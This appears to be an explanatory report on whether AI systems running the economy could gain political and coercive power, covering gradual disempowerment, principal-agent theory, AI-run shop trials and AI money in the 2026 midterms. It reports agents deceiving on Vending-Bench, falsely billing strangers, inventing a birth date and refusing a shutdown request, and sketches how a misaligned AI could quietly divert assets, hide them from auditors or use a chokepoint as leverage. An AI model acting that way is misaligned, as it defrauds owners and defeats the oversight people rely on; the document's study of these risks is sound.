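# Whether AI control of economic resources converts into political and military power

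## The claim, its premises and its terms

In many accounts of the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI), economic control leads directly to political power. AI systems first come to do most of the work of running firms, banks, farms and supply chains, and then the systems, or the people who direct them, can defy governments or give them orders. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether the second development follows from the first. The answer affects what a government worried about losing control should protect.

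The forecast that AI will run the economy implies that humans will lose control only if running production leads to holding power. Machines already do most of the heavy physical work in rich countries without governing anything. Unlike cranes and looms, AI systems make decisions, but so do hired managers, and owners can still dismiss them.

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes two meanings of "power". Power-to is the capacity to get things done, which money, technology and raw materials all provide. Power-over is the ability to make other people do what they otherwise would not. When one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses by definition, but a gain in power-to can benefit others, as when a researcher gets rich by curing a cancer. People usually expect AI systems to seek power because money and technology help with almost any goal.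 That reason concerns power-to, so it does not by itself show that humans would be disempowered. Bales thinks further argument could close this gap, since some resources are scarce and a rich agent can use its wealth to acquire power over others. The case would be fairly simple if AI systems used force, but if they traded instead, someone would still have to explain how economic relations disempower people.

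In full, the argument needs five premises:

1. AI systems come to run a large share of the economy.
2. Their control of it is not fully answerable to human owners.
3. Control of resources changes political decisions.
4. Control of resources also brings command of armed force, or safety from it.
5. States do not reverse this in time.

Even if premise 1 is true, some of the other four may be false. If premise 2 is false, the argument still works but leads to a different conclusion, that the humans who own the systems end up able to defy the state. If premise 3 is true but premise 4 is false, the result resembles a very rich lobby, which wins votes on tax law but still has to obey the police. The claim of permanence depends on premise 5, because a government that gives way this year and takes the asset back next year has not lost control. Some writers accept only part of the argument. Beren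 Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), expects human owners to lose control of an AI-run economy fairly quickly but human political power to last longer.

### The route through economic integration

The fullest statement of the argument is *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors published in January 2025. A version titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* followed for the machine-learning conference ICML. Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without anyone planning to seize power.

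The paper makes six core claims. Large social systems such as governments and markets currently serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees this. People keep the systems serving them through deliberate acts such as voting and shopping, and also because the systems need human labour and thought, a need that is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. As that need shrinks, both influences weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want. Where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. The systems also affect each other, so economic power can shape regulation, which then yields more economic power. If enough of the systems stop serving people at the same time, humans end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to meet their own basic needs.

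In premise 3, competition drives the process. According to *Position*, decision-makers who resist pressure to replace people are outcompeted by those who give in, and firms that gain from replacement use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. The paper offers less on premise 4. In its scenario, humans lose what once made institutions responsive to them, and no AI system needs to acquire an army. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who largely agrees with the paper, writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that its biggest omission is an account of the public's ability to rebel. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the paper simply assumes AI-enhanced security forces would hold off a revolution.

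Premise 2 should also be stated more explicitly. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), expects AI to stay decentralised, with plenty of human ownership and lasting checks and balances, and sees no reason why AI systems in China and America would collude against people. His point about ownership bears on the scenario, but his point about collusion doesn't, because the scenario doesn't require AI systems to collude, revolt or disobey. In reply, Mowshowitz added a seventh assumption, which the paper leaves unstated: AI systems will increasingly act without any owner's practical control, because owners who insist on control will lose to owners who give it up. Without something like that assumption, humans keep the wealth, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that they would keep the income too.

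Jedlička objects most strongly to premise 5, arguing that gradual scenarios leave out collective action, conflict and any feedback that would slow the process. They also assume that AI spreads evenly through countries with very different institutions. The historical cases give this critique only modest support. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812 and rioters attacked threshing machines in 1830–1834, but Jedlička grants that the direct effects were often short-lived. Differences between countries support it more strongly, because a loss of control that is both global and permanent requires the European Union, China and the United States all to fail to reverse it, and their AI rules already diverge.

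The older, opposing view holds that whoever runs the economy keeps control of it only as long as those who command the soldiers allow. Rulers with soldiers have often taken their rich subjects' wealth.

### Force, ownership and dependence

The standard definition behind that view comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) defined the state as a human community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a given territory. Everyone else, such as a private security guard, may use force only as far as the state permits. The definition does not mention wealth, so a state could be poorer than its largest company and still be a state. According to Weber, monarchs created this monopoly by expropriating the people who held the means of war, administration and finance in their own right.

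In Weber's account, however, force is not enough. A ruler also needs a staff kept obedient by pay and honour, and control of the material means of administration. If the staff own those means, the ruler has to share power with them. The argument about AI could build on this, because a government that rents its administration from a supplier gives up some of the control that monarchs had taken.

This report distinguishes five kinds of power, ranging from owning an asset to commanding force. *Ownership* is the legally enforced right to direct an asset, take its income and dismiss its managers. *Operational control* means making the day-to-day decisions about the asset, whoever legally owns it. *Political influence* is the ability to change what a government decides. *Leverage* is influence that comes from being able to withhold something the other side needs and cannot soon replace. *Coercive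 power* is command of people or machines that can seize, detain, injure or kill.

*Conversion* is the step from control of economic resources to political influence or coercive power. It is fairly common but not automatic. The sociologist Michael Mann divides the sources of power into ideological, economic, military and political. *Extreme power concentration*, a forum post that applies this scheme to AI, observes that people can turn each kind of power into the others, but that the four stay surprisingly independent. For instance, a powerful FBI official may have no good way to become very rich or famous.

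For leverage there is a more exact rule. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, treated power as a property of a relation, so that "X has power" has no content until one adds over whom. A's dependence on B, written Dab, rises with how much A cares about goals that B can help or hinder. It falls with how easily A can reach those goals elsewhere, counting the cost of going elsewhere. A's power over B, written Pab, is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. The rule is then

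Pab = Dba,

or in words, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. The same holds in the other direction (Pba = Dab), and Pab minus Pba gives A's advantage.

Emerson specified the direction of these relationships but left their exact form to observation, so the rule is more useful for ranking cases than for measuring them. It implies that B, the weaker side, can improve its position by caring less about the goal or finding another source for it. B can also give A more reason to value the relationship, or cut off A's alternatives, usually by forming a coalition. The rule also allows power to extend beyond the matter on which the dependence rests. For example, someone who depends on another person for affection may give in to that person about a crime.

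States have long used the same logic in trade. A paper on industrial policy, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), credits Albert Hirschman with the founding idea, from 1945, that a large state draws in smaller partners' trade and then exploits their dependence. This dependence is sharpest at a *chokepoint*, a part of a supply chain or network that others must use and cannot quickly replace. A state with jurisdiction over a chokepoint can shut its adversaries out and gather information from whatever passes through.

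### An AI system that runs a port

Suppose a country imports most of its food and fuel through one port. An AI system assigns berths, drives the cranes, clears customs papers and schedules the trains and lorries inland. A private company owns both the port and the system, under a concession from the state.

Operational control already gives the system considerable influence on an ordinary day. It can move one importer's ships to the head of the queue and delay another's until the fruit on board rots. Its records cover every cargo, so it also has information about who is buying what. It can do all this without any politician's agreement. The company's staff can overrule the system, but only if they notice what it is doing, and a small bias in a timetable is hard to spot.

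The system legally owns nothing. Courts would enforce the company's right to sell the cranes and keep the harbour fees, and the shareholders' right to replace the directors, but the system has none of these rights.

Political influence may develop without anyone seeking it. If transport officials rely on the system's forecast of the delays that a new safety rule would cause, the forecast helps shape their decision on it. The company can also seek influence in a more familiar way, by paying lobbyists with harbour fees.

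An actor gains leverage when it can credibly threaten to stop the traffic, and Emerson's two variables indicate how much. If the warehouses hold sixty days of food and crews can restore manual operation in ten, a stoppage would be expensive but survivable. If the food lasts ten days and the repair takes sixty, the government faces fifty days of shortage and might well give way on a tax or a court case unrelated to shipping.

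Control of the port gives an AI less coercive power than any other kind. The AI could kill someone on the quay with a crane, or gain leverage over an army by halting the railway and stranding its ammunition. But it could not use the crane or the railway to arrest a minister or keep a platoon out of the control room. The soldiers, however, would not necessarily know how to run the trains after seizing the control room.

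All of this changes if the system itself holds the power. It would have to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its owners or users did not intend, because otherwise it would have no demand of its own to make. An open threat would also reveal the misalignment. Once the system had held up ships to extract a concession, the government would have good reason to build a second port, train crews and commission other software, which is Emerson's remedy of finding another source. Quietly biasing the schedules would serve such a system better and for longer. Its best protection is that switching it off would cause the same stoppage it could threaten, but it loses that protection if the port can run without it.

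The company can make its demands openly, and within limits most governments would call that ordinary politics. But the police can arrest its directors, and its title to the port depends on state-run courts. The state also depends heavily on the company. A cabinet could cancel the concession overnight, but if the engineers left and the software stopped working, the state would own the port without being able to run it. If premise 2 holds, the directors have a weakness too, because they may be unable to keep their promises to the government about how the port will behave.

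If the state itself owns and directs the system, defying the state is no longer at issue, and the system gives the state power over its citizens instead. Officials could keep fuel from a rebellious province by changing a timetable. They would also no longer need dockworkers, who can halt traffic in a port run by hand. Mowshowitz attributes much of ordinary people's power over their rulers to their ability to strike, rebel or simply not be there to do the work, and expects them to lose that power when the work no longer requires them. By Emerson's rule, the dockworkers' power over the government falls as the government depends on them less, even though nobody has seized anything. The government would still depend on its soldiers and police for as long as they remain human.

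## Whether an AI that manages wealth holds the power of wealth

AI agents already spend real money, though so far mostly in small sums, through bank accounts and cards that belong to a person or a company. Premise 2 depends on whether, as the sums grow, owners could still direct, check and dismiss the systems that run their businesses. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from experiments in which a company lets a model run a small business.

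### Businesses that AI systems run now

In *Project Vend*, which began in 2025, Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, restocked the shelves. Under its instructions, Claude owned the shop and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It lost money. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and offered a staff discount even though nearly all its customers were staff.

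The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used newer models with better tools, and the loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic still withheld any means of payment, so the AI shopkeeper had to check with a human before buying anything. A second agent, added as chief executive to impose discipline, was less useful. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and, as Anthropic noted, shared many of its blind spots. At one point the shopkeeper announced that a member of staff had been elected the real chief executive, and the human overseers had to take back control.

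Andon Labs then opened a shop in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna picked the stock and hired the staff after phone interviews. By August 2026 the shop had made sales but no profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described it as losing money fast.

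Luna also has less authority than the headlines suggest. The lab formally employs the workers. When one of them was late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. It recommended dismissal only after the lab told it to look up the policy, and humans reviewed and carried out the decision. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes the lab's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, who doubts that humans could run the vending machine much better. But he grants that the agents do worse as the business gets more complicated.

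The newest test gave the agents more freedom. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the strongest public models each started five online businesses. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account and a debit card, and traded for 77 hours from 30 November 2026 (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 lost money. Together they made 12 sales and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first, with an average loss of $89 per business, because it spent little. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203 per business. Three days is a very short trial, and many human founders would also have been losing money by then.

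Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an earlier trial with worse results. Seven models each received $300, a computer and an order to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had earned anything, and one had billed strangers $12,431 for work it had never done.

Agents seem to do better with businesses that already have customers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue at one of the three had risen by 127.7%, while another was still 3% below its level at purchase and the third was too new to judge. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions, but the software can change some of its own organisation. After two agents kept handing the same task back and forth, the network rewrote its rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes.

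Premise 2 is false in all of these cases, because a company owns the money and can end the experiment when it likes. That is weak evidence about the future, however, because the agents mostly failed through incompetence, and better models may be more competent. A more important question is whether a competent agent would report honestly to its owner.

Simulations give some reason to worry about that. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a model runs a simulated vending business for a year, dealing with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. The only score is the owner's final balance, and Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000. On Vending-Bench, several Claude models behaved deceptively. A later release behaved better, but Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 moved back towards the earlier behaviour.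 Deceit that raises the score makes the owner richer, so it is not theft from the owner. But owners have to rely on their managers' reports, which are less trustworthy if a manager lies when it is profitable.

### Owners and managers before AI

Owners of large firms handed daily management to others long before AI. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance. Many had thousands of shareholders, none of whom held enough stock to choose the directors. The largest shareholder in American Telephone & Telegraph held less than 1%. In such a company, the managers in practice nominate the directors and collect the votes of absent shareholders, so they can keep themselves in office. Berle and Means classified 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the group's wealth, as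 controlled by management. The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin objected in 1974 that they had firm evidence of management control for only about 22% of the companies, and had often inferred it because they knew of no large owner.

Managers in that position can serve themselves by raising their own pay, buying other firms for the prestige of running a bigger company, or giving contracts to friends. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, where the principal is the owner and the agent is whoever acts for the owner. Michael Jensen and William Meckling (1976) defined its cost as the sum of what owners spend on monitoring, what managers spend on assurances of good behaviour, and the loss that remains after both. Some loss nearly always remains, because at some point hiring another auditor costs more than it saves.

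Shareholders have done well out of companies they do not run. Accounts, courts, takeovers and the threat of dismissal have kept what they lose to managers tolerable. The separation of ownership and control that Berle and Means described therefore does not by itself take wealth away from owners, but it does give managers some of the influence that goes with wealth. An executive can decide where to put a factory and how to spend the lobbying budget, though both belong to other people. An AI system in the same job could have similar influence without owning any shares.

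### What an AI manager adds

An AI manager could make thousands of deals between two board meetings. An owner who insisted on approving each one would lose most of the benefit of using it, so owners would probably come to approve only a few large decisions, as has happened at Skyfall.

Scale makes a bigger difference. The managers Berle and Means studied were separate people, many of them rivals, whereas a single AI model could run many firms at once, with the same habits in each. Owners usually detect a bad manager by comparing results with those of similar firms, but this doesn't work if those firms have the same manager. Anthropic pointed out after its first trial that agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons. In the second trial, the AI chief executive was overly generous, which suggests that an AI supervisor may not help much unless it differs from the AI it supervises.

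Owners also cannot check some decisions at all. Beren Millidge argues that investors already have little control beyond preventing the worst abuses, because managers know the business and have more reason to attend to it. He expects the gap between owners and managers to widen when managers are faster and more intelligent and work in industries the owners do not understand. People could then lose practical control of the economy while still owning nearly all of it.

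Some differences between an AI and a human manager favour the owner. An AI has no obvious use for luxuries or for favours to relatives. Its owner can record everything it does, test copies of it on invented cases, and replace it overnight. These advantages depend on the owner being able to interpret the records, and on the AI behaving the same way when it does not suspect a test.

Replacing the system also requires that it accept being replaced. In a trial that Lichtenberg describes, a journalist asked an Andon Labs purchasing agent to shut itself down and hand control to a human, and it refused. The journalist was a customer, and a good manager would not resign at a customer's request, so this refusal is less alarming than refusing its owner would be.

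### Whether software can own property

The businesses in the *Make Me a Million-Bench* trial met a legal obstacle in ordinary sign-up forms. Some forms asked for a date of birth. Google's Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to give a false one, Faisal reports. GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. These forms are meant for legal persons, or for those acting for them. A legal person is a human being or an organisation that can own things, make contracts and go to court. Software does not qualify, and the law treats it as property.

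The law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way around this in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and in later work. His method uses the limited liability company, an American form of business whose owners, called members, largely set its internal rules. A person sets up a company as its only member and signs an operating agreement that commits it to doing whatever a particular AI system decides. The person transfers the system and some money to the company, then resigns. The company now has no members, but it can still own property and sue, and its own rules require it to follow the software. The company legally owns the assets, but it has no members who could dismiss the AI as manager.

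But companies are supposed to have members, and a model statute that many American states have adopted dissolves a company after 90 days without any. Bayern reads the 90-day limit as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), replies that this takes the words out of context. Legislators allowed a gap so that a company could find a new member when the last one died or left. Scherer thinks courts would be very unlikely to read that gap as granting legal personality to software, which the legislators had never considered.

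Scherer's prediction of what a judge would do seems safer. Even if Bayern is right about the text, a legislature could close the loophole with one sentence. Someone would also have to give the money away first, and people who are happy to let software run their company usually want to keep the profits. A misaligned system could more easily have a cooperative human hold title on its behalf, or use cryptocurrency, which anyone with the secret key can spend whatever the law says about ownership. But neither option would give the system a right that a court would enforce.

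### Who receives the income

If software owns nothing, the income from an automated economy has to go to someone else. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson uses this point to object to Kulveit, Douglas and their co-authors, who expect people's economic influence to fall once nobody needs their labour. Davidson agrees that wages would disappear but points out that people also receive income from what they own.

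If AI systems earn no wages, everything the economy produces becomes income from capital, such as profit, rent and interest. Humans own the capital, so as a group they still receive all the income, and they can have very capable AI systems invest it for them.

Suppose instead that AI systems earn wages and may keep them. Their numbers can grow much faster than a human population, because adding a worker only takes more computing hardware. If a copy costs $1 an hour to run and earns $20, firms will keep adding copies until competition pushes the wage close to $1. An AI worker on that wage can pay for its electricity and hardware but cannot save. Thomas Malthus similarly expected the number of human labourers to grow until wages only just kept them alive.

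If wages stay above that level, perhaps because chips are scarce, the state could, Davidson argues, tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

He does not expect everyone to prosper. Only a small fraction of people own much capital, so he thinks the process would concentrate wealth heavily among them. To spread the wealth, he suggests that the state give everyone money from taxes on AI, make them invest it, and let them spend only the returns.

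The argument about wages is persuasive for legal ownership but applies less to control, as Davidson concedes. He allows that people could lose out if imperfectly aligned systems took over more decisions about production and consumption for them and served them badly. But he sees no reason why competition would push owners to give up their capital as well. An owner can compete by letting AI systems earn money without any supervision, and still own the proceeds.

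Kulveit answers that income can be yours in name while you have little say in it. His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax office, whose predecessors collected customs for the Crown from about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a real say in the taxes and spent the proceeds. Now the office collects taxes in the King's name, but he decides nothing about them. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose these powers quietly, since Charles I fought a civil war over his and was beheaded. The objection has some force, because human owners might also notice that they were losing control and fight.

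Kulveit adds that people would depend more on the state, because property and taxation both rely on it. Davidson asks why this dependence would increase, given that property already relies on the state. One answer is that most people who lose their savings today can still work, but in the economy under discussion they could not.

### The lesson of the landed aristocracy

Millidge doubts that owning all the capital at the start would be enough, citing what happened to Europe's landowners. Before industrialisation, this small class held most of the continent's capital and ran its politics. Landowners were better placed than anyone to supply the enormous investment that factories, canals and railways needed, yet within one or two centuries they had become a minor force.

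Part of his explanation is that the most valuable kind of capital changed from land to mills, mines and machines. Most of the growth came from new firms, and many of those started with a small loan and expanded out of their own profits. Because they did, outsiders had little chance to buy in, though a landowner could in principle have bought a share of everything. In the discussion of Davidson's essay, a commenter replying for Kulveit raised the same problem with AI companies, observing that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

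Landlords also knew less about industry than about farming. They could predict roughly what a field would yield and set the rent to take nearly all the surplus, but they could not tell how much a factory on that field would earn, so the industrialist kept the difference and reinvested it. Millidge expects human investors to be just as ignorant about new ventures run by AI. If they fail to capture even 1% of the gains in each round of growth, the part they miss compounds, and the original owners' share shrinks geometrically.

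The industrialists, however, were people, and courts protected what they earned. The newcomers who outgrow today's investors may also be people, such as the founders of AI companies. AI systems could take the industrialists' place only if they kept the wealth that owners fail to capture, either because the law let them or because nobody noticed. Most of Millidge's causes explain how old owners lose to new ones. Only the last, that managers know far more than owners, directly supports premise 2.

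Some noble families are still rich, and people often point to them in reply, but they are the survivors. Revolutions and land reforms ruined many others, and of the three or four million nobles in eighteenth-century Europe, probably few have descendants who could live on the rents. A family can also stay rich while its share of the country's wealth falls to almost nothing. Millidge accepts that many aristocrats' descendants live better than their ancestors did, and he expects people in general to live better in an AI economy too. But his claim is about their share of wealth, which matters more for power than comfort does.

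A better reply is that landowners never had managers whose goals fully matched their own. If AI managers are fully aligned with their owners, the principal-agent problem disappears. The lords would have kept their share, or close to it, if they had all employed brilliant industrialists whose only ambition was to enrich the family.

This is right if the managers are aligned specifically with the owners. Kulveit expects the AI systems inside a government or a large company to be aligned with the institution, which may not put the interests of the people nominally in charge first. A system could also be loyal to its developer. If one developer's models ran thousands of firms, the developer might end up directing its customers' wealth, and the power would go to humans who did not own the assets.

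Davidson thinks partial misalignment would not last, because people could set millions of AI researchers to work on correcting it. He also describes the opposite case, in which correction gets harder as the systems become more capable, and people tolerate the faults to stay competitive. At the extreme, owners would have to use systems that kept more than 99% of the value for the systems' own aims. Davidson considers this coherent but not very likely.

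### Losing 2% a year

Diverting much less than 99% would be enough if it went on for a long time. Suppose AI managers run all of an economy's productive assets for human owners, and each year divert 2% of the assets they manage to their own purposes. They might overpay suppliers run by other copies of themselves, or keep data centres busy on projects that no owner requested. The 2% rate is invented, but it is close to the annual fee that hedge funds have long charged openly.

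If diverted assets grow at the same rate as the rest, growth cancels out of the calculation. After t years the owners direct a share of

(1 − 0.02)^t

of the total. After 50 years that is 0.98^50, or about 36%. They lose their majority after 35 years.

The owners might not feel poorer, and they may still legally own everything. With growth of 5% a year, the whole economy is more than 11 times larger after 50 years, and the part that the owners direct is about four times larger than when they started. They see a return of 2.9% each year, which looks respectable unless they know that 5% was possible. If every manager diverts at the same rate, they can't discover the shortfall by comparing their manager's results with a competitor's.

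Audits would slow the loss. If they cut the diversion to 1% a year, the owners would still direct about 61% of the wealth after 50 years. But auditors can only stop diversion they recognise, and an overpriced contract is hard to recognise when only the manager understands what it is for.

Dismissal works better, provided that it comes early and the replacement is honest. Replacing the manager with another copy of the same model would achieve nothing. Owners who change managers after ten years still direct 82% of the assets and keep that share from then on. They may also get the rest back, because an AI has no legal title to what it diverted and a court could order the assets returned if someone can trace them.

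Davidson's tax would stop the decline at a certain point, which audits alone would not do. Suppose the state takes half of the annual return on the diverted assets and passes it to the owners, with growth still at 5%. The owners then direct about 59% after 50 years, and their share never falls below about 54%, because the tax brings in more as the diverted part grows. A higher rate would stop the decline sooner. This assumes that the state still enforces its tax and property laws, and that its inspectors can find assets that the managers have a strong incentive to hide. Inspectors who relied on the same models as the firms might not find them.

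## How far money buys political decisions

Audits, court orders and taxes could limit an AI manager's gains, but they depend on laws that legislators can change. Anyone who profits from an automated economy, whether an owner or a misaligned system, therefore has a reason to spend money to change those laws. Premise 3 assumes that control of resources can change what legislators decide.

*Gradual Disempowerment* lists four ways in which economic power affects the state: lobbying, campaign donations, corruption, and politicians' wish to keep their constituents prosperous. The last requires no payment, since governments fear losing investment whether or not anyone lobbies them. The paper's example of paid influence is the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to sway governments and public attitudes.

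A donor's money may buy access, meaning a meeting with an official who can act on a request. It may also influence a vote, which is worth more because the legislator does something she would not otherwise have done. Controlling a government would mean making most of its decisions, including who holds office. The Medici, a family of bankers, came close to that in fifteenth-century Florence, but nearly all the modern evidence concerns access and votes.

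Cohen, in *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, similarly distinguishes ordinary regulatory capture, by which the rich protect a source of income, from attempts to rebuild public institutions so that the rich can direct them. Her American example of rebuilding is the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk. She adds that technology billionaires still need a strong and wealthy state, because their fortunes depend on it. But President Trump created the department by executive order and could have closed it the same way, so any power Musk had there depended on Trump.

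### Whose preferences become law

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure influence across all national policy. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a particular change, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people on middle incomes and those at the 90th percentile, and recorded which major interest groups were for or against the change.

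On their own, the opinions of average citizens predict policy fairly well, but their effect falls almost to zero once the statistical model also includes affluent citizens and interest groups. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people favoured, and about 45% of those that four in five favoured. Support from interest groups made a similar difference.

This finding is limited evidence about whether payment influences policy, because the data on citizens cover their opinions but not their donations. Affluent people also vote more and know more officials, and most legislators are affluent themselves, so policy could follow affluent opinion without anyone paying for it. Someone at the 90th income percentile is more likely to be a professional, such as a dentist, than a billionaire. All three variables together explain less than a tenth of the variation in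 which policy changes were adopted.

In 2017, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in *When do the Rich Win?* and found that majorities of the middle and the affluent agreed on 1,594 of the policies, or 89.6%, so in most cases it made no practical difference which group the government followed. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that chance could easily explain. Some of the affluent's wins were on liberal policies, such as access to the abortion pill RU-486, which the middle opposed. Enns argues in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that even where the two groups differ in their level of support, policy ends up about where it would if politicians had ignored the affluent.

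But counting wins understates the influence of the affluent. *Do the Affluent Override Average Americans?* (2020), which compares 22 definitions of disagreement, concludes that win rates are an unreliable measure of influence. Most proposals fail no matter who supports them, so a group that tends to oppose change will often win without having any influence. The middle opposed 107 of the 185 proposals on which the two groups disagreed, the affluent opposed the other 78, and only 60 of the 185 passed. If the government had ignored both groups and passed the proposals each group supported at the same rate, the affluent would have won about 87 times and the middle about 98. In fact, the affluent won 98 times and the middle 87.

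Adoption rates avoid this problem. Proposals that only the affluent favoured passed 37% of the time, compared with 26% for those that only the middle favoured. This advantage is modest, and the affluent won mostly by blocking proposals, which accounted for 58 of their 98 wins. Blocking may be enough for an industry that mainly wants to avoid new taxes and rules.

### What a donation obtains

The effect of donations on politicians' votes is hard to measure because donors choose whom to support. If they give to politicians who already agree with them, the money will seem to have bought votes they would have got anyway. If they give to undecided politicians, who often still vote against them, the money will seem useless even when it persuades some.

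*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman 2016) reports an experiment that avoided this problem. In the summer of 2013, the liberal campaign group CREDO Action asked the offices of 191 members of the House of Representatives for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. All 191 belonged to the same party, and none had co-sponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen of the group's members had agreed to attend, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The offices were in matched sets of three. In each set, one office chosen at random received an email calling the visitors "active political donors", and the other two received an email calling them "concerned constituents".

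Of the offices that read about constituents, 2.4% (three offices) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 12.5% (eight offices) of those that read about donors. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, but the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting with anyone at all (48% against 43%), so the label mainly raised the rank of the person they met.

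The effect is probably larger for big donors. The emails included no names or amounts and no claim that the visitors had given to that legislator, whereas a major donor often hands over the cheque in person. The experiment provides almost no evidence about votes. Nine legislators co-sponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and Congress never voted on it.

Companies donate far less than we would expect if a modest donation could buy a regulation worth millions, which counts against the idea that votes are for sale. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder concluded in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003) that most people donate because they like taking part in politics. But donors may also spend little because the possibility that they will spend is enough to influence politicians. Kalla and Broockman compare researchers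 who count only the money spent to a police force that judges the importance of guns in robberies by counting the shots fired.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 are a more direct test, because AI companies and investors spent heavily to influence how they would be regulated. They mostly used super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

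The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the industry aimed to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. Leading the Future's main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, so AI companies were partly opposing each other.

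*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts total spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that favour AI safety or oppose the industry. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports another count of $79 million across 68 seats. Neither figure measures spending on advertisements made with AI, which candidates used in campaigns on every subject. The table shows the main contests, and most of its general-election figures come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

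| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Industry groups: $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative pro-AI group: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
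| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation: $612,000 against her in November | Buckhout won the primary, then lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
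| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost in November |

The New York primary was by far the most expensive. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, which made him an obvious target. Leading the Future spent money to defeat him and he lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Lasher rejected both companies in his victory speech and promised to regulate them.

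In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Among competitive races, it spent the most in South Carolina, where the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

We cannot tell from the results how many votes the money moved. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, helped by anger over data centres. Most of the industry's candidates in close races were Republicans, and they might have lost by more without its help. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, two groups critical of the industry, opposed 11 candidates between them. All 11 lost, but some would probably have lost anyway.

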